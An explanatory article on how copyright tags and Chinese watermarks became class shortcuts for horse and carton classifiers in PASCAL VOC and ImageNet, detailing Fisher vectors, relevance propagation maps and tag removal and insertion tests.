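# Copyright tags and watermarks as class shortcuts in PASCAL VOC and ImageNet classifiers

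## The two datasets, the two marks and what counts as a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to a class such as "horse" or "carton". It learns from labelled photographs and can come to rely on anything in them that helps predict the label, even if it isn't part of the object. One example is text that owners put on their pictures. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found that a classifier with a high score for horses relied largely on a copyright tag, a small source line in the bottom-left corner of some horse photographs. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) laid semi-transparent Chinese text over photographs of things other than cartons, including a goldfish, and classifiers changed their answer to "carton".

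Both cues are marks, meaning text or logos that an owner has laid over a photograph. The carton mark is a watermark of semi-transparent Chinese characters across the centre of the picture. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that many carton photographs also have a domain name or a timestamp in the bottom-right corner. *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many other classes in the same dataset.

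### PASCAL VOC 2007 and ImageNet-1k

The horse photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007. VOC stands for Visual Object Classes, a yearly object recognition contest that began in 2005, and PASCAL was the European research network that funded it. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by the organisers Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes the 2007 dataset as 9,963 consumer photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with 24,640 annotated objects in 20 classes. A photograph can have several labels, such as "person" and "horse" for a rider in a paddock, so a VOC classifier makes a yes-or-no decision for each class.

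The organisers divided the photographs roughly in half, with 5,011 for training and validation and 4,952 for testing. According to the kit they sent to contestants, Everingham and Winn's *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (2007), contestants fit the classifier to the training images, use the validation images to choose its settings, and may then train on both together. The test images are only for the final score, and the organisers withheld their labels until the contest ended. Each class makes up nearly the same proportion of both halves. For example, 287 of the training and validation photographs contain a horse, as do 274 of the test photographs.

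ImageNet-1k, the source of the carton photographs, is far larger. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, count 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 images in each. Each class also has 50 validation images and 100 test images. The classes are much finer than those of VOC (120 breeds of dog where VOC has "dog"), and each photograph has exactly one label. Since the organisers have kept the test labels hidden in every edition after 2010, researchers often report results on the validation images instead, as Li and colleagues do. "Validation accuracy" in ImageNet work is therefore often the equivalent of a test score in a VOC paper.

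The two datasets also differ in how their parts were collected, which matters for the marks. Both halves of VOC come from a single pool of photographs. The ImageNet organisers took their training images from an existing collection and gathered the validation and test images separately, using the same procedure.

Both teams checked their labels. An organiser reviewed every VOC annotation, and when Everingham and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of one error in the 2007 data, a wrongly recorded viewpoint. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found five wrong labels. These checks cannot catch a copyright tag or watermark, because a photograph of a horse with a copyright tag in the corner is still correctly labelled "horse".

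### Average precision and top-1 accuracy

VOC scores each class by average precision (AP). For every test photograph the classifier outputs a number expressing its confidence that the picture contains, say, a horse, and the scoring software sorts the photographs from the highest number to the lowest. At any point in that list, precision is the share of photographs so far that really contain a horse. Recall is the share of all the horse photographs that have turned up by then. AP is the mean precision at eleven levels of recall:

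AP = (1/11) × [p(0) + p(0.1) + p(0.2) + … + p(1)]

Here p(r) is the highest precision that the classifier reaches at a recall of r or more. If a classifier puts half of the 274 horse photographs at the very top of the list and scatters the other half at random among the remaining images, its AP is a little under 60%. Everingham and colleagues wanted a method that recognises only side views of cars, however reliably, to score lower because of the cars it misses. mAP is the mean AP over the twenty classes.

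The organisers would have learned very little from plain accuracy, because a program that answered "no horse" to every test photograph would be right more than 94% of the time.

ImageNet's classes are balanced in the validation set and each picture has one label, so a simpler measure is enough. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the correct one. However, it can hide poor performance on a single class. Each class has 50 validation images, so one misclassified carton photograph lowers accuracy on cartons by two percentage points, but getting every carton wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a point.

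### What makes a cue a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but has no lasting connection with the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar account, but defines shortcuts as decision rules and identifies them by elimination. Most rules a classifier might follow do not fit the training images. Some that do fit fail on new images from the same source, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcuts are rules that work on both sets of images but fail when images differ systematically from the training data, for example in the objects' position or background. The intended rule still works on those images.

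Usage in the field is looser than this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) observes that researchers mostly use "shortcut" and its near-synonyms informally, and argues that the strength of a correlation should not decide whether it is spurious. The horse tag supports this argument, because it is a shortcut even though most horse images in VOC lack it. It appears on only about a fifth of them, according to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019).

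Water under a boat is a harder case for the definition. The classifier that relied on the copyright tag was a Fisher vector classifier, a method from before deep learning that summarises local texture statistics and scores them with a linear model. Bach and colleagues found that on boat pictures it responded mainly to the water below the hull, whereas a deep neural network responded to the boat. They call water a "contextual" feature and the copyright tag an "artefactual" one. The connection between boats and water is real and holds outside the dataset, but it is incomplete, since some boats stand on trailers. Geirhos and colleagues treat the similar case of cows on grass as a shortcut, because classifiers that have learned it fail on a cow at the beach.

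The VOC community had argued about context well before anyone noticed the tag. In *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition*, Ponce, Berg and colleagues grant that a road may help a classifier recognise a car, but warn that the same classifier may then miss a car in a field. They also report that, on the 2005 VOC images, a classifier of the period did no better with features from the object and its background together than with features from the object alone. This suggests that the background helps less than one might expect, though the result concerns only one method and a better one might get more out of the background. Whether it is a fault to rely on water to recognise boats seems to depend on the job. It may do no harm in sorting harbour photographs but a good deal in searching a boatyard. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) likewise say that the judgement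 of a suspicious feature often depends on what people expect of the model and what they know of the subject.

The copyright tag is clearly a shortcut. It identifies the source of the picture, and the same horse photographed by someone else would have no tag. The carton watermark is slightly less clear. Li and colleagues report that the characters name carton factories or their contact persons, and they conjecture that such text is linked with cartons across the web. If so, Chinese text across a web picture is some evidence that the picture advertises boxes. But it is evidence about who published the picture. A box in someone's kitchen has no watermark, and putting the text over a picture of a goldfish doesn't change what the picture shows.

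An attacker can also plant a cue on purpose. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that when users pay an outside party to train a network, a dishonest trainer can build in a backdoor. Their street-sign classifier worked normally except that it identified stop signs with a special sticker as speed-limit signs. The backdoor could survive retraining for a different task, where the sticker cut accuracy by 25% on average. The sticker is the trigger, and a definition in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) still requires the trigger to be "adversary-chosen".

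Taken literally, the definition above also makes a trigger a shortcut, since it predicts the label in the poisoned training data and has no connection with speed limits. It differs from a copyright tag because it is added deliberately and, as Anders and colleagues explain, because the images are given false labels. An attacker typically adds the trigger to images from many classes and replaces their true labels with the target class. Only the trigger then indicates the new label, so a network that fits those images has to depend on it and learns to let it override everything else. A tagged horse photograph still contains a horse, so the classifier can use the animal and the tag together, which makes the tag's effect weaker and, in their view, harder to detect.

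### Why a test set from the same source misses the mark

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network trained on them classifies new pictures with the same arrangement very well. When the shapes appear in other positions, it does no better than guessing, because it had learned location and ignored shape. The first test could not have revealed this, however many pictures it used, because a rule based on location and a rule based on shape give the same answers on every picture that keeps the arrangement.

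The same thing happens with real photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007. The copyright tag appears in both the training and test images, so a classifier that learns to rely on it also scores better on the test. In the comparison by Bach and colleagues, the Fisher vector classifier reached an AP of 80.45% on horses, close to the neural network's 81.60%. Over all twenty classes, the network led by 12 points, with an mAP of 72.12% against 59.99%. These scores made horses look like one of the older method's strengths. The dataset had been in use for eight years by then, and Lapuschkin and colleagues say that the tags had gone unnoticed.

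Researchers call it Clever Hans behaviour when a classifier reaches the right answer through a shortcut. Clever Hans was a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that it was responding to involuntary cues in its questioner's body language.

A shortcut can stop working on images from a different source. Ponce and colleagues describe the results on the two test sets of the first VOC contest, in 2005. For one, the organisers pooled existing image collections and split them at random into training and test images. For the other, they collected images from new sources, such as Google image search and local photographs. Scores were lower on the new images, but these were also harder in other ways, so a trial with the objects left out is better evidence. On the random split, background features alone were often enough to identify the class,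 but on the new images they did little better than chance for bicycles. The organisers kept worrying about this, and in a later set of slides, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues ask whether classifiers learn "Object or Scene".

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) pasted birds onto land and water scenes and added a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark, so that both the scene and the watermark went with the bird's class most of the time. A standard network scored 98.9% on test images that followed the same pattern, but 66.5% on the worst-scoring combination of bird, scene and watermark. The scene accounts for part of the drop, and by the paper's measure the network relied on the scene more than on the watermark.

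Cartons depart from this pattern. According to Li and colleagues, many carton images in ImageNet's training set have the watermark, but none of the 50 in the validation set do. The watermark rule therefore brings no benefit on the validation images, but it seems wrong to call it overfitting, as a strict reading of Geirhos might, because those images are a separate collection. The rule would have helped on a random slice of the training images set aside for testing. The scores do reflect the mismatch. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network, got 48% of the validation cartons right, against 76% over all classes. Such a figure proves little on its own, because a class can score badly for other reasons, such as the size of its objects. The neural network of Bach and colleagues had an AP of only 35% on bottles, which fill about 7% of the picture on average in the 2012 edition of VOC.

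## How a relevance map traces a prediction back to pixels

Relevance maps, not test scores, revealed the copyright tag. A relevance map is an image showing how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's score for one class. Bach and colleagues made their maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the score backwards through the classifier until it reaches the pixels. Each backward step retraces a forward one, so the explanation starts with how a Fisher vector classifier computes a score.

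### From the photograph to the score

The classifier follows a recipe from *The devil is in the details* (Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues, 2011), which compares five ways to encode images. It first resizes the photograph so that neither side exceeds 480 pixels, and discards the colour. It then computes a SIFT descriptor, a standard summary of local texture, for each of thousands of small, overlapping patches. SIFT divides a square patch into a 4 × 4 grid of cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each cell, which gives 128 numbers.

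According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the cells are 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels wide, and patches of each size start one cell width apart. Each patch is four cells across, or 16 to 40 pixels, and a photograph of 480 by 360 pixels yields roughly 18,000 descriptors. These descriptors capture a copyright tag well because small printed letters have many sharp edges. They capture the colour of a horse's coat only as a shade of grey.

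Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, then reduces each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80. Chatfield and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and saved memory.

The next step compares the descriptors with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that the researchers fit beforehand to descriptors from the training images. The mixture has 256 components. Each is a bell-shaped cluster of similar textures, with a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 80 numbers. A descriptor belongs to every component to some degree between 0 and 1, and its degrees add up to 1. For each component and each of the 80 numbers, the classifier calculates two deviations:

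first deviation = 1/(N√c) × Σ q(i) × (x(i) − μ)/s

second deviation = 1/(N√(2c)) × Σ q(i) × [(x(i) − μ)²/s² − 1]

Here x(i) is the number in question for descriptor i, and q(i) is how strongly that descriptor belongs to the component. The component has mean μ, standard deviation s and share c of the mixture, and the sum runs over all N descriptors. The first deviation is positive when the component's patches lie above its mean on average. The second is positive when they are more spread out than the component predicts. Dividing by √c amplifies the rarer components.

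A Fisher vector contains two deviations for each combination of the 80 numbers and 256 components, or 40,960 numbers in total. It holds no information about where in the picture a texture appears. To add some, the classifier computes a separate vector for each of eight areas (the whole image, three horizontal strips and four quarters) and joins them into one list of 327,680 numbers.

The eight areas matter when a mark always sits in the same place. A patch in the bottom-left corner counts towards the whole image, the bottom strip and the bottom-left quarter. Since the deviations are averages over an area's descriptors, the patch weighs about four times as much in the quarter as in the whole image. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the separate areas make a classifier more likely to rely mainly on whichever part of the list correlates best with the label.

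The classifier then normalises the list in two steps. It first replaces each number with the square root of its absolute value, keeping the original sign, which raises small values relative to large ones (0.01 becomes 0.1, while 0.81 becomes only 0.9). It then rescales the list so that the squares add up to 1.

The last step is a linear support vector machine. During training it learns a weight for every number in the list, chosen to separate the images that contain a horse from those that do not by as wide a margin as possible. The score is a weighted sum:

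f = b + Σ w(d) × x(d)

where x(d) is the number in position d of the list (a "dimension"), w(d) is its weight and b is a constant. A score above zero means "horse". Each of the twenty VOC classes has its own set of weights.

Chatfield and colleagues reached an mAP of 61.69% with this recipe, 1.7 points more than the classifier that Bach and colleagues examined. That classifier's wider patch spacing may explain part of the difference, because Chatfield and colleagues found that denser sampling raises accuracy.

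### From the score back to the pixels

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by a constraint that many formulas can satisfy. The constraint is conservation. At every stage of the way back, the relevances must add up to the score:

f = Σ R(d) = Σ R(i) = Σ R(p)

The sums run over the dimensions d of the list, then over the descriptors i, then over the pixels p. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it.

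Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful, as the same paper shows with a counterexample. If a score of 2 comes from two features that contribute 3 and −1, relevances of 3 and −1 conserve the score. Relevances of 1.5 and 0.5 also conserve it, but they split the score in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignore its sign. They therefore present the second feature as evidence for the class when it was evidence against it. A sensible rule must also reflect how the classifier computed the score in its forward pass.

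For the support vector machine such a rule is easy to find, because its score is already a sum. Each dimension receives its own term, plus an equal part of the constant:

R(d) = w(d) × x(d) + b/V

where V is the number of dimensions. This split is exact.

LRP next divides the relevance of each dimension among the descriptors. Every dimension began as a sum over descriptors, so each descriptor gets a share in proportion to what it added. If m(d,i) is the amount that descriptor i added to dimension d, then

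R(i) = Σ R(d) × m(d,i) / M(d)

where M(d) is the total of these amounts over all descriptors, and the sum runs over the dimensions. If the total is zero, the descriptors share the relevance equally. The square root that the classifier took afterwards affects how much relevance a dimension has, but it does not change the proportions in which the descriptors share it.

If three descriptors add 3, 1 and −1 to a dimension with a relevance of 0.6, their total is 3. They therefore receive 3/3, 1/3 and −1/3 of the relevance, or 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. These values add up to 0.6, as conservation requires. The last descriptor gets a negative value because it reduced the total.

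The rule breaks down when the amounts nearly cancel. Had the descriptors added 3, 1 and −3.99, the total would be 0.01 and the relevances would be 180, 60 and −239.4. They still add up to 0.6, but this one unimportant dimension would swamp the map. The remedy is a stabiliser, a positive constant ε that moves the total away from zero:

R(i) = Σ R(d) × m(d,i) / (M(d) ± ε)

with a plus sign if the total is positive and a minus sign if it is negative. With ε = 1, the extreme values shrink to about 1.78, 0.59 and −2.37. The price is conservation. In the original example the denominator becomes 4, so the descriptors receive 0.45, 0.15 and −0.15. These add up to 0.45, and a quarter of the relevance has disappeared.

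Lapuschkin and colleagues used a stabiliser at this step for the Fisher vector classifier. A larger stabiliser makes more relevance disappear. With ε = 100, the three descriptors in the example would together receive less than 0.02 of the original 0.6. A large stabiliser also makes each descriptor's relevance nearly proportional to R(d) × m(d,i), so dimensions in which the amounts almost cancel no longer dominate. A reader can then use the map to rank the regions of a picture, but its values are not fractions of the score, so they can't show that the tag supplied, say, 70% of the score.

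The final step spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch:

R(p) = Σ R(i) / area(i)

where the sum runs over the descriptors whose patches cover pixel p, and area(i) is the number of pixels in the patch. A relevance of 0.6 on the smallest kind of patch gives each of its 256 pixels about 0.0023. Away from the borders of the photograph a pixel lies under 64 patches, 16 of each size, and adds up what it gets from all of them.

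Bach, Binder and colleagues colour a relevance map by dividing every pixel's relevance by the largest absolute value in the picture. They point out that the strongest pixel then always gets the strongest colour, even in a picture without the object, where the largest value may be little more than noise. Dividing by the largest value across a set of pictures keeps differences in strength between pictures visible. Readers therefore need to know which scaling the maps use when comparing bright patches on different maps.

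### The same rules in a neural network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectifier, which turns negative totals into zero. The sum inside a neuron has the same form as the sum inside a dimension of the Fisher vector, so the same rule applies. If neuron j has relevance R(j) and input i added z(i,j) to its total, the input receives

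R(j) × z(i,j) / Σ z(i,j)

from that neuron, with the sum running over the inputs. An input usually feeds several neurons, and its relevance is the sum of what it receives from them. LRP starts from the output neuron for "horse", whose relevance is the score, and repeats the step layer by layer until it arrives at the pixels. Some relevance stays behind with the biases unless the researchers redistribute it.

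Near-cancellation is a problem here too. Besides the stabiliser, the original LRP paper offers a rule that treats positive and negative amounts separately:

R(j) × [α × z⁺(i,j) / Σ z⁺(i,j) + β × z⁻(i,j) / Σ z⁻(i,j)]

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the positive and negative parts of z, and α + β = 1. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 throughout their network. With a relevance of 0.6 and amounts of 3, 1 and −1, this gives 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6. The total is still 0.6, but the input that pulled the other way now gets three times as much negative relevance as under the simple rule. Two maps of one prediction can thus differ because of the rule alone.

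A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so Lapuschkin and colleagues send all the relevance to the neuron that supplied it. At the end, for each pixel, they add up the relevance of its red, green and blue values.

The network's maps are much finer than those of the Fisher vector classifier. Each neuron that takes pixels as input has a separate weight for each one, so LRP can assign different relevance to two neighbouring pixels. A SIFT descriptor summarises the brightness changes in a patch and does not keep the link to single pixels. Spreading the relevance evenly over the patch works around this but lowers the resolution. On a Fisher map, the relevance of a thin line of text forms a blurred blob that extends past the letters. The blob's position is informative, but its outline is a poor guide to which pixels the classifier used.

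### Checking the maps against the classifier

A map that highlights the horse looks convincing, and one that highlights an empty corner looks broken, but a viewer's impression is no test of either. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, proposed a check that depends only on the classifier. They destroy the regions of a picture one after another, starting with the most relevant, and record the score after each step. If the map ranks the regions well, the score should fall quickly. Their measure is the average fall over L steps:

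AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [f(0) − f(k)]

where f(k) is the score after k steps and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. They then average the result over all pictures. (The letters stand for "area over the perturbation curve".) If a score drops from 10 to 6, 5 and 4 in three steps, the value is 3.75. If destroying regions in random order lowers it to 9, 8 and 7, the value is 1.5.

They applied the check to neural networks on 5,040 images from each of three collections, one of them ImageNet. Each step replaced a 9 × 9 pixel square with random values, and a hundred steps destroyed 15.7% of the picture. They repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP had the highest values on all three collections, ahead of random order and two older kinds of map. One of these older kinds, sensitivity analysis, measures how much a small change to each pixel would alter the score. It did worse than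 random order on one of the collections, which shows that a map can fail to beat that baseline.

Random squares are unlike anything in the training data, so the noise itself may cause some of the fall. The random order introduces the same kind of noise, so comparing the two orders is more informative than looking at the fall alone. The evaluation came from the group that had developed LRP, although the measure does not use the conservation rule and is not designed to favour LRP.

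The original LRP paper offers another kind of evidence, from an experiment in which the right answer was known in advance. The classifier learned to detect polygons in small artificial pictures that could also contain circles. It belonged to the same broad family as the Fisher vector method but encoded the descriptors differently. On the resulting map, polygons had positive relevance, circles had weakly negative relevance and the empty background was close to zero. Pixels just outside a shape took on the colour of the shape, as expected with patches 36 pixels wide.

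The perturbation results are evidence that LRP maps of neural networks rank image regions well on average over many pictures. Any single map could still be wrong, and finding a shortcut like the horse tag may start with a single map.

### The outside-inside relevance ratio

VOC comes with a rectangle, or bounding box, around every annotated object. This allows a simple summary of where the relevance lies. For each picture of a class, Lapuschkin and colleagues divide the mean relevance outside the boxes by the mean relevance inside them:

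μ = (mean of R(p) outside the boxes) / (mean of R(p) inside the boxes)

In this 2019 version, both means include only pixels with positive relevance. Averaging over all pictures of a class gives one figure per class, and a high figure suggests that the classifier relies on the surroundings.

For most classes, the ratio was much lower for the neural network than for the Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on context for aeroplanes and even more for boats, and it scored well on both. The network had fairly high ratios for chairs, dining tables and sofas. These often appear in the same cluttered rooms, and Lapuschkin and colleagues think the network uses features of one piece of furniture to recognise another.

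The ratio can mislead because it compares average relevance per pixel. If 20,000 pixels inside the horse's box have a total relevance of 2, and 2,000 pixels in a corner have a total of 1, the means are 0.0001 and 0.0005. The ratio is then 5, although two-thirds of the positive relevance lies inside the box. If another 18,000 pixels outside the box had a trace of positive relevance, too little to change the total noticeably, the ratio would fall to about 0.5, even though the classifier would be using the tag just as much as before.

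The ratio also doesn't identify what the classifier relies on. Relevance counts as outside whether it falls on a hurdle, a copyright tag or a rider's head above the horse's box. Grass between the horse's legs counts as inside, because the box is a rectangle. The carton watermark would be even harder to detect this way, because it runs across the centre of the picture, where the carton usually is, and much of its relevance would count as inside. A high ratio is a reason to look at the maps for that class, but the classifier may still rely on a mark when the ratio is low.

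### Relevance and cause

Even an accurate map does not establish that the highlighted region causes the prediction. LRP divides up the score for the given picture, while a causal claim concerns what the score would be if the picture were different. A region's relevance can differ from its causal effect even in very small examples.

The square root step in the Fisher vector classifier shows how a patch's relevance can differ from the drop in score when that patch is removed. With the other steps left out and a weight of 1, two patches that contribute 8 and 1 to a total of 9 give a score of √9 = 3. LRP assigns the larger patch 8/9 of that score, or about 2.67, but removing the patch would lower the score by only 2, from 3 to √1 = 1. The final rescaling complicates the comparison further, because erasing one part of a picture changes the numbers for all the rest.

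Max-pooling can produce a much larger discrepancy between a neuron's relevance and the effect of removing its input. If two neurons supply values of 5.0 and 4.9, the first receives all the relevance. Erasing whatever activated it lowers the pooled value by only 0.1, because the second neuron then supplies the maximum. The map for a picture with two good cues for "horse" may therefore highlight only one of them, even though the classifier would still predict "horse" without it.

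Samek and colleagues add that the evidence for a class may have no specific location, since it may lie in the statistics of the whole image or in the absence of something. A map also has only one value per pixel, so it cannot separate a semi-transparent character from the cardboard beneath it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that no available explanation traced the whole causal chain from input to output. A bright corner on a relevance map is a reason to suspect that the classifier is relying on the copyright tag, but measuring the tag's effect on the prediction requires erasing the tag and running the classifier again.

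## Testing the horse tag by removing it and adding it

Bach and colleagues compared two classifiers that had nearly the same AP on horses but very different relevance maps. On one horse photograph, the neural network's map highlights the animal, while the Fisher vector classifier's map has almost all its relevance in the bottom-left corner. The researchers looked closely at that corner and found the copyright tag. They erased it and ran both classifiers again. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues, largely the same group, described a second removal test and also added the tag to a picture of a car.

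### Erasing the tag

Without the tag, the Fisher vector classifier missed the horse. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the strong positive relevance in the corner disappeared while the rest of the relevance map stayed the same. The remaining evidence, including the horse itself, did not bring the score above zero. The neural network still recognised the horse, and its map did not change noticeably.

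The second test used another horse photograph and gave the same result for the Fisher vector classifier. The papers show no other removal tests on horses. In the main text of their article, Lapuschkin and colleagues write that cutting the tag from horse images "significantly weakens" the classifier's decision, but they do not say how many images they edited. Later accounts can make the finding sound more general. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), for example, simply states that the classifier fails without the tag.

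Two photographs show that the tag can decide a prediction, but not how often it does. The researchers may have picked them because the corner was so bright on their maps, in which case the typical effect is smaller. Whether the decision changes is also a poor measure of the effect's size. A drop in score from 0.1 to −0.1 changes "horse" to "no horse", while a drop from 2.0 to 0.5, more than seven times as large, leaves the decision unchanged.

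### Adding the tag to a car

For the opposite test, Lapuschkin and colleagues placed a sports car on a green meadow in an image. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the copyright tag, the classifier detected one. The two versions differ only in the tag, so the tag caused the change, and this time there was no horse in the image to contribute to the score.

However, the meadow may have helped raise the score for "horse". Horses often stand on grass, and the Fisher vector classifier relies on the surroundings for many classes, so the score may have been close to zero before the tag was added. Adding the tag to a picture of a car in a street or a sofa in a living room would be a stricter test.

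The article describes the prediction as changing from "car" to "horse". Since VOC classifiers predict each class separately, a tag can add the label "horse" without removing "car". The supplement describes only the prediction for "horse".

Neither paper reports an insertion test on the neural network. Erasing the tag is a weak test of a classifier that recognises horses well. If the network had learned both the animal and the tag, the animal alone might keep the score high. A learned response to the tag would be easier to detect if the tag were added to a picture without a horse.

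### From single photographs to the whole class

Bach and colleagues also averaged the relevance maps of each class over a random sample of 47 to 177 images. For horses, the Fisher vector classifier's average map is brightest along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, while the network's is brightest around the centre. This is good evidence that the first photograph was not a fluke. It does not show that most horse maps have a bright corner, because a few strong responses can dominate an average.

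The VOC 2007 images fit the first of these patterns better. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag on about a fifth of the horse images, or roughly 57 photographs for training and validation and 55 for testing. They trace these to a single horse-themed online image repository. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports more broadly that horse pictures on Flickr very often had a copyright watermark.

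The closest thing to a class-wide test used unedited photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the horse images in the test set into those with the tag and those without, compared each group with all the test images that contain no horse, and reported the recall. The Fisher vector classifier had considerably higher recall on the tagged images, but the tag made little difference to the network's recall.

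This comparison covers the whole test set, but the two groups may differ in more than the tag. Photographs from one repository may share a camera angle, a typical distance from the horse or a kind of background. The neural network provides a partial check, because it should also have done better on the tagged horses if they were simply easier to recognise. They could still be easier for a classifier based on local texture in a way that makes no difference to a neural network.

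The same analysis shows how such comparisons can mislead. Both classifiers did better on photographs with hurdles, which would suggest that both use hurdles as a cue, but the network's maps place the relevance on the horse and the rider's knees. Many of these photographs show a horse from the front in mid-jump, so its bounding box is tall and narrow, and the network found every horse in the group with the tallest boxes. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network was responding to the horses, and that hurdles just tend to appear with horses in this pose. Confirming this without relying on the maps would require editing the hurdles out.

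Neither paper reports an AP for horses after erasing the tag from every tagged test photograph, nor do the later studies of the tag discussed below. All of this classifier's published scores on horses therefore come from images with the tags in place.

### Why the network did not react

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer three reasons for the difference between the classifiers. One is that the Fisher vector classifier describes eight areas of the image separately, so it can more easily rely on a tag that tends to appear in the same place. Another is that the VOC 2007 training set is small and not very diverse. Many of its horse photographs come from horse shows, so a classifier can do well on them by recognising hurdles and tags.

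The third reason is that the network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and "sorrel", a kind of reddish-brown horse. Adapting it to VOC (fine-tuning) then mostly meant connecting features it already had to the new label.

Bach and colleagues had earlier pointed to the network's depth and to its training on many classes at once, which they think favours features of natural objects over low-level ones such as copyright text. They also noted that the Fisher vector classifier received images up to 480 pixels long, while the network's were 256 pixels long before cropping. Letters 10 pixels high in a 480-pixel image would be only about 5 pixels high in a 256-pixel one. Small print and fine texture are both easier to detect in a larger image. On sheep, where the network led by 74.04% to 49.58%, the Fisher vector classifier relied on the texture of the wool and the network on the animal's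 outline.

The cropping could matter even more. To make its maps, the network received only the central 227 × 227 pixels of a 256 × 256 square, which cuts off 14 or 15 pixels on each side. A portrait photograph fills the square from top to bottom, so it loses the lowest 6% of its height, and a small line of text at the edge could disappear. Erasing the tag would then have no effect, because the network never received it. A landscape photograph has padding above and below, so the crop removes only the left end of the tag. The training crops did include the corners, so the network could have learned a tag that the test crop sometimes left out.

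The authors do not discuss a simpler explanation, the difference in training data. They trained the Fisher vector classifier on VOC 2007 but fine-tuned the network on VOC 2012, a later collection with more than twice as many training photographs. If the tag is missing or rare in the 2012 horse photographs, the network had little opportunity to learn it, whatever its depth or pretraining.

It is unclear from the two papers whether VOC 2012 contains the tag, since their count of tagged images covers only the 2007 data. Lapuschkin and colleagues found only marginal differences between the two editions in how often classes appear together, but that comparison didn't cover the tag. Looking through the 2012 horse photographs would settle this. Until someone reports such a count, the network's lack of response is weak evidence that neural networks resist this kind of shortcut.

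### Neural networks that do respond to the tag

In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) later found the opposite result for another neural network, the widely used VGG-16, which they trained on VOC 2007. To see how far a relevance map depends on chance features of the network, they computed many maps of the same prediction, randomly switching off some of the neurons each time. About a hundred maps were enough for a stable result in their experiments.

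They then took the 5th percentile of the relevance at each pixel. If this value is positive, about 95% of the maps have positive relevance at that pixel. On a VOC horse photograph, the tag in the bottom-left corner had high relevance even in this 5th-percentile map. Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) used the same training set-up in a follow-up, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. They report high relevance for the tag on two horse photographs, and for the rider as well on one of them.

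The 95% figure refers to variants of one trained network applied to one photograph, not to a share of horse photographs or of separately trained networks. The bright corner is therefore unlikely to be noise in a single map. But neither study erased the tag or added it to other pictures, so the causal evidence is weaker than for the Fisher vector classifier.

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* trains a third neural network to detect anomalies, using ImageNet pictures as normal examples and VOC horses as anomalies. The network outputs a 28 × 28 grid of values whose sum is the anomaly score, so the grid shows directly which parts of a picture contribute to the score. In some horse photographs, the values were high on the tag and low elsewhere. Bars, grids and fences also had high values.

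Every anomaly in this set-up comes from one dataset and every normal picture from another, which makes shortcuts unusually easy to learn. Any difference between VOC and ImageNet photographs helps the detector, even if it has nothing to do with horses. The paper does not state which edition of VOC it used, and it does not include a removal test either.

| Classifier | Training images | Size of the input | Response to the tag |
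|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector classifier | VOC 2007 | longest side up to 480 pixels | yes, on maps and in removal and insertion tests |
| Neural network compared with it | ImageNet, then VOC 2012 | longest side 256 pixels, then a 227-pixel crop | none on maps or in a removal test |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007, ImageNet pretraining not stated | shortest side 224 pixels, then a 224-pixel crop | yes, on maps |
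| Anomaly detector | VOC horses against ImageNet, edition not stated | 224 × 224 pixels, no crop | yes, on maps |

These results weaken some of the explanations. Separate image areas can't be necessary for learning the tag, since neither VGG-16 nor the anomaly detector uses them. Each value in the anomaly detector's grid depends on a window of only 62 × 62 pixels, so the detector seems to recognise the tag mainly by its appearance. High resolution isn't necessary either. A 4:3 photograph measures about 299 × 224 pixels before VGG-16's crop and 256 × 192 before the other network's crop and padding, so the letters are only a sixth larger for VGG-16.

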